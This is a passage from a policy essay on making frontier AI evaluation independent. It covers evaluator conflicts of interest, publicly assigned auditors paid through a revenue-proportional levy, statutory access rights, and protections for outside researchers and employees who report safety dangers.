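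The institutes also recruit from the companies they test. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. In April 2024, the US Commerce Department put Paul Christiano, who used to run a safety team at OpenAI, in charge of safety at the American institute. He has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. These ties don't show that either man favoured a former employer, and a government that refused to hire such people would struggle to do the testing. But governments could bar new staff for a year from assessing a former employer, and require them to sell their shares.

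Politicians can put pressure on the institutes too. In 2025, both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institute's name, and the Trump administration told the American one to focus more on national security and competitiveness. New governments are entitled to change priorities, but if an institute isn't established by law, they can take away its purpose just by announcing it. A statute could give the institute a multi-year budget, a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish its methods, which politicians could then remove only by openly repealing the law.

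### Assigned evaluators and a common fund

Developers could no longer choose their own evaluators if a public body assigned them, as the trial in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. British law already lets a financial regulator appoint an outside expert to examine a bank at the bank's expense. For AI, an agency could pick an evaluator at random from the licensed organisations able to do the job, and the developer could object only on the grounds of a specific conflict of interest.

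Because experts are scarce, an agency could begin by auditing whether companies follow their own frameworks. These audits need less specialised knowledge than tests for biological weapons. If only one group could do a specialised test, the agency could still hire that group and set the terms.

Officials might also choose evaluators to please the industry or the president. Companies have many opportunities to influence officials. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its proposal for federal AI rules on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. In California, the working groups that advise on criteria for verification organisations must include engineers from competing AI companies. The Commerce Department, which would license evaluators under the FRONTIER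 Act, ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June.

A developer that picks its own evaluator can choose a sympathetic one. If evaluators were drawn publicly from a published list, capture would still be a real danger, but a company that wanted a sympathetic evaluator would have to influence the list, where rivals and reporters could notice. The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports, so more than one office could read them.

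A common fund would cover audit fees. Illinois already requires each large developer to pay a share of what it costs the state to administer the Act, and it could extend this levy to pay for the audits. Suppose two developers each need a $5 million audit, and one earns $500 million a year while the other earns $49.5 billion. If each hires its own auditor, the smaller company pays 1% of its revenue and the larger about 0.01%. Under a levy proportional to revenue, both pay 0.02%, which is $100,000 for the smaller company and $9.9 million for the larger.

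The larger company would object that it was paying for its rival's audit, and an agency that controlled the money might spend too much. Capping the levy by law and publishing audit costs would limit overspending. The industry might also lobby to keep the fund small. Writing the funding formula into law, so that officials didn't have to renegotiate it every year, would make that harder.

### A right to enter

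Assigned evaluators and a common fund would depend on developers granting access. A statutory right of access would cover models, staff and documents, and would apply to models in internal use as well as those about to be released. Illinois grants some of this access. The Commission has more, but only for its investigations.

Developers mainly object that every visitor could leak a secret or lose a laptop. The safeguards that Charnock and colleagues describe would reduce this risk, and the law could make it a crime for an evaluator to disclose trade secrets. But a developer shouldn't decide alone which safeguards are enough. A ban on taking notes might prevent a leak, but an auditor who had to memorise a 300-page file would probably miss things. A judge or technical referee could decide such disputes within a few days.

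Governments might also gain access that they are too short-staffed to use. If an agency has ten specialists and a proper assessment takes five of them two months, it can do at most 12 a year. Licensed evaluators could use that access on the agency's behalf, which is another reason to assign them publicly.

### Protecting researchers and employees

Some problems will come to light only if someone without an official role looks for them or speaks up. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But a company can still sue a researcher or close her account, and it isn't clear that the policy covers every test of a model's behaviour. Neither the Illinois Act nor the two new Californian laws protect outside researchers.

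Lawmakers could turn the voluntary safe harbour that Stanford's researchers proposed into a legal right. Developers would object that criminals could call themselves researchers when caught. The law could exclude most criminals by protecting only people who avoid harming users, don't keep other people's data, and tell the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

Employees have more protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. An employee can sue, and if she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Illinois's law closely follows California's but adds to the duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI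 Safety Law* (2026). Large developers there must let these employees report anonymously, update them every month, and share the reports with directors every quarter, though a director accused in a report doesn't see it.

Both laws are narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem by chance may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The danger must involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who thinks a test was sloppy might not be protected unless the test also broke the company's published framework.

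The laws also protect reports only to certain people, such as the attorney general, federal authorities and managers. Outside evaluators aren't on either law's list. Part of Tomek Korbak's job at OpenAI was to explain test results to METR, an outside evaluator. An employee fired for explaining a worrying result to METR couldn't count on these laws. Lawmakers could add registered auditors and licensed evaluators to the lists. These evaluators would already have a duty of confidentiality, which limits the risk of leaks that companies would worry about. In Illinois, the auditor already has a right to the unredacted documents, so an employee who tells him which page to read reveals very little.
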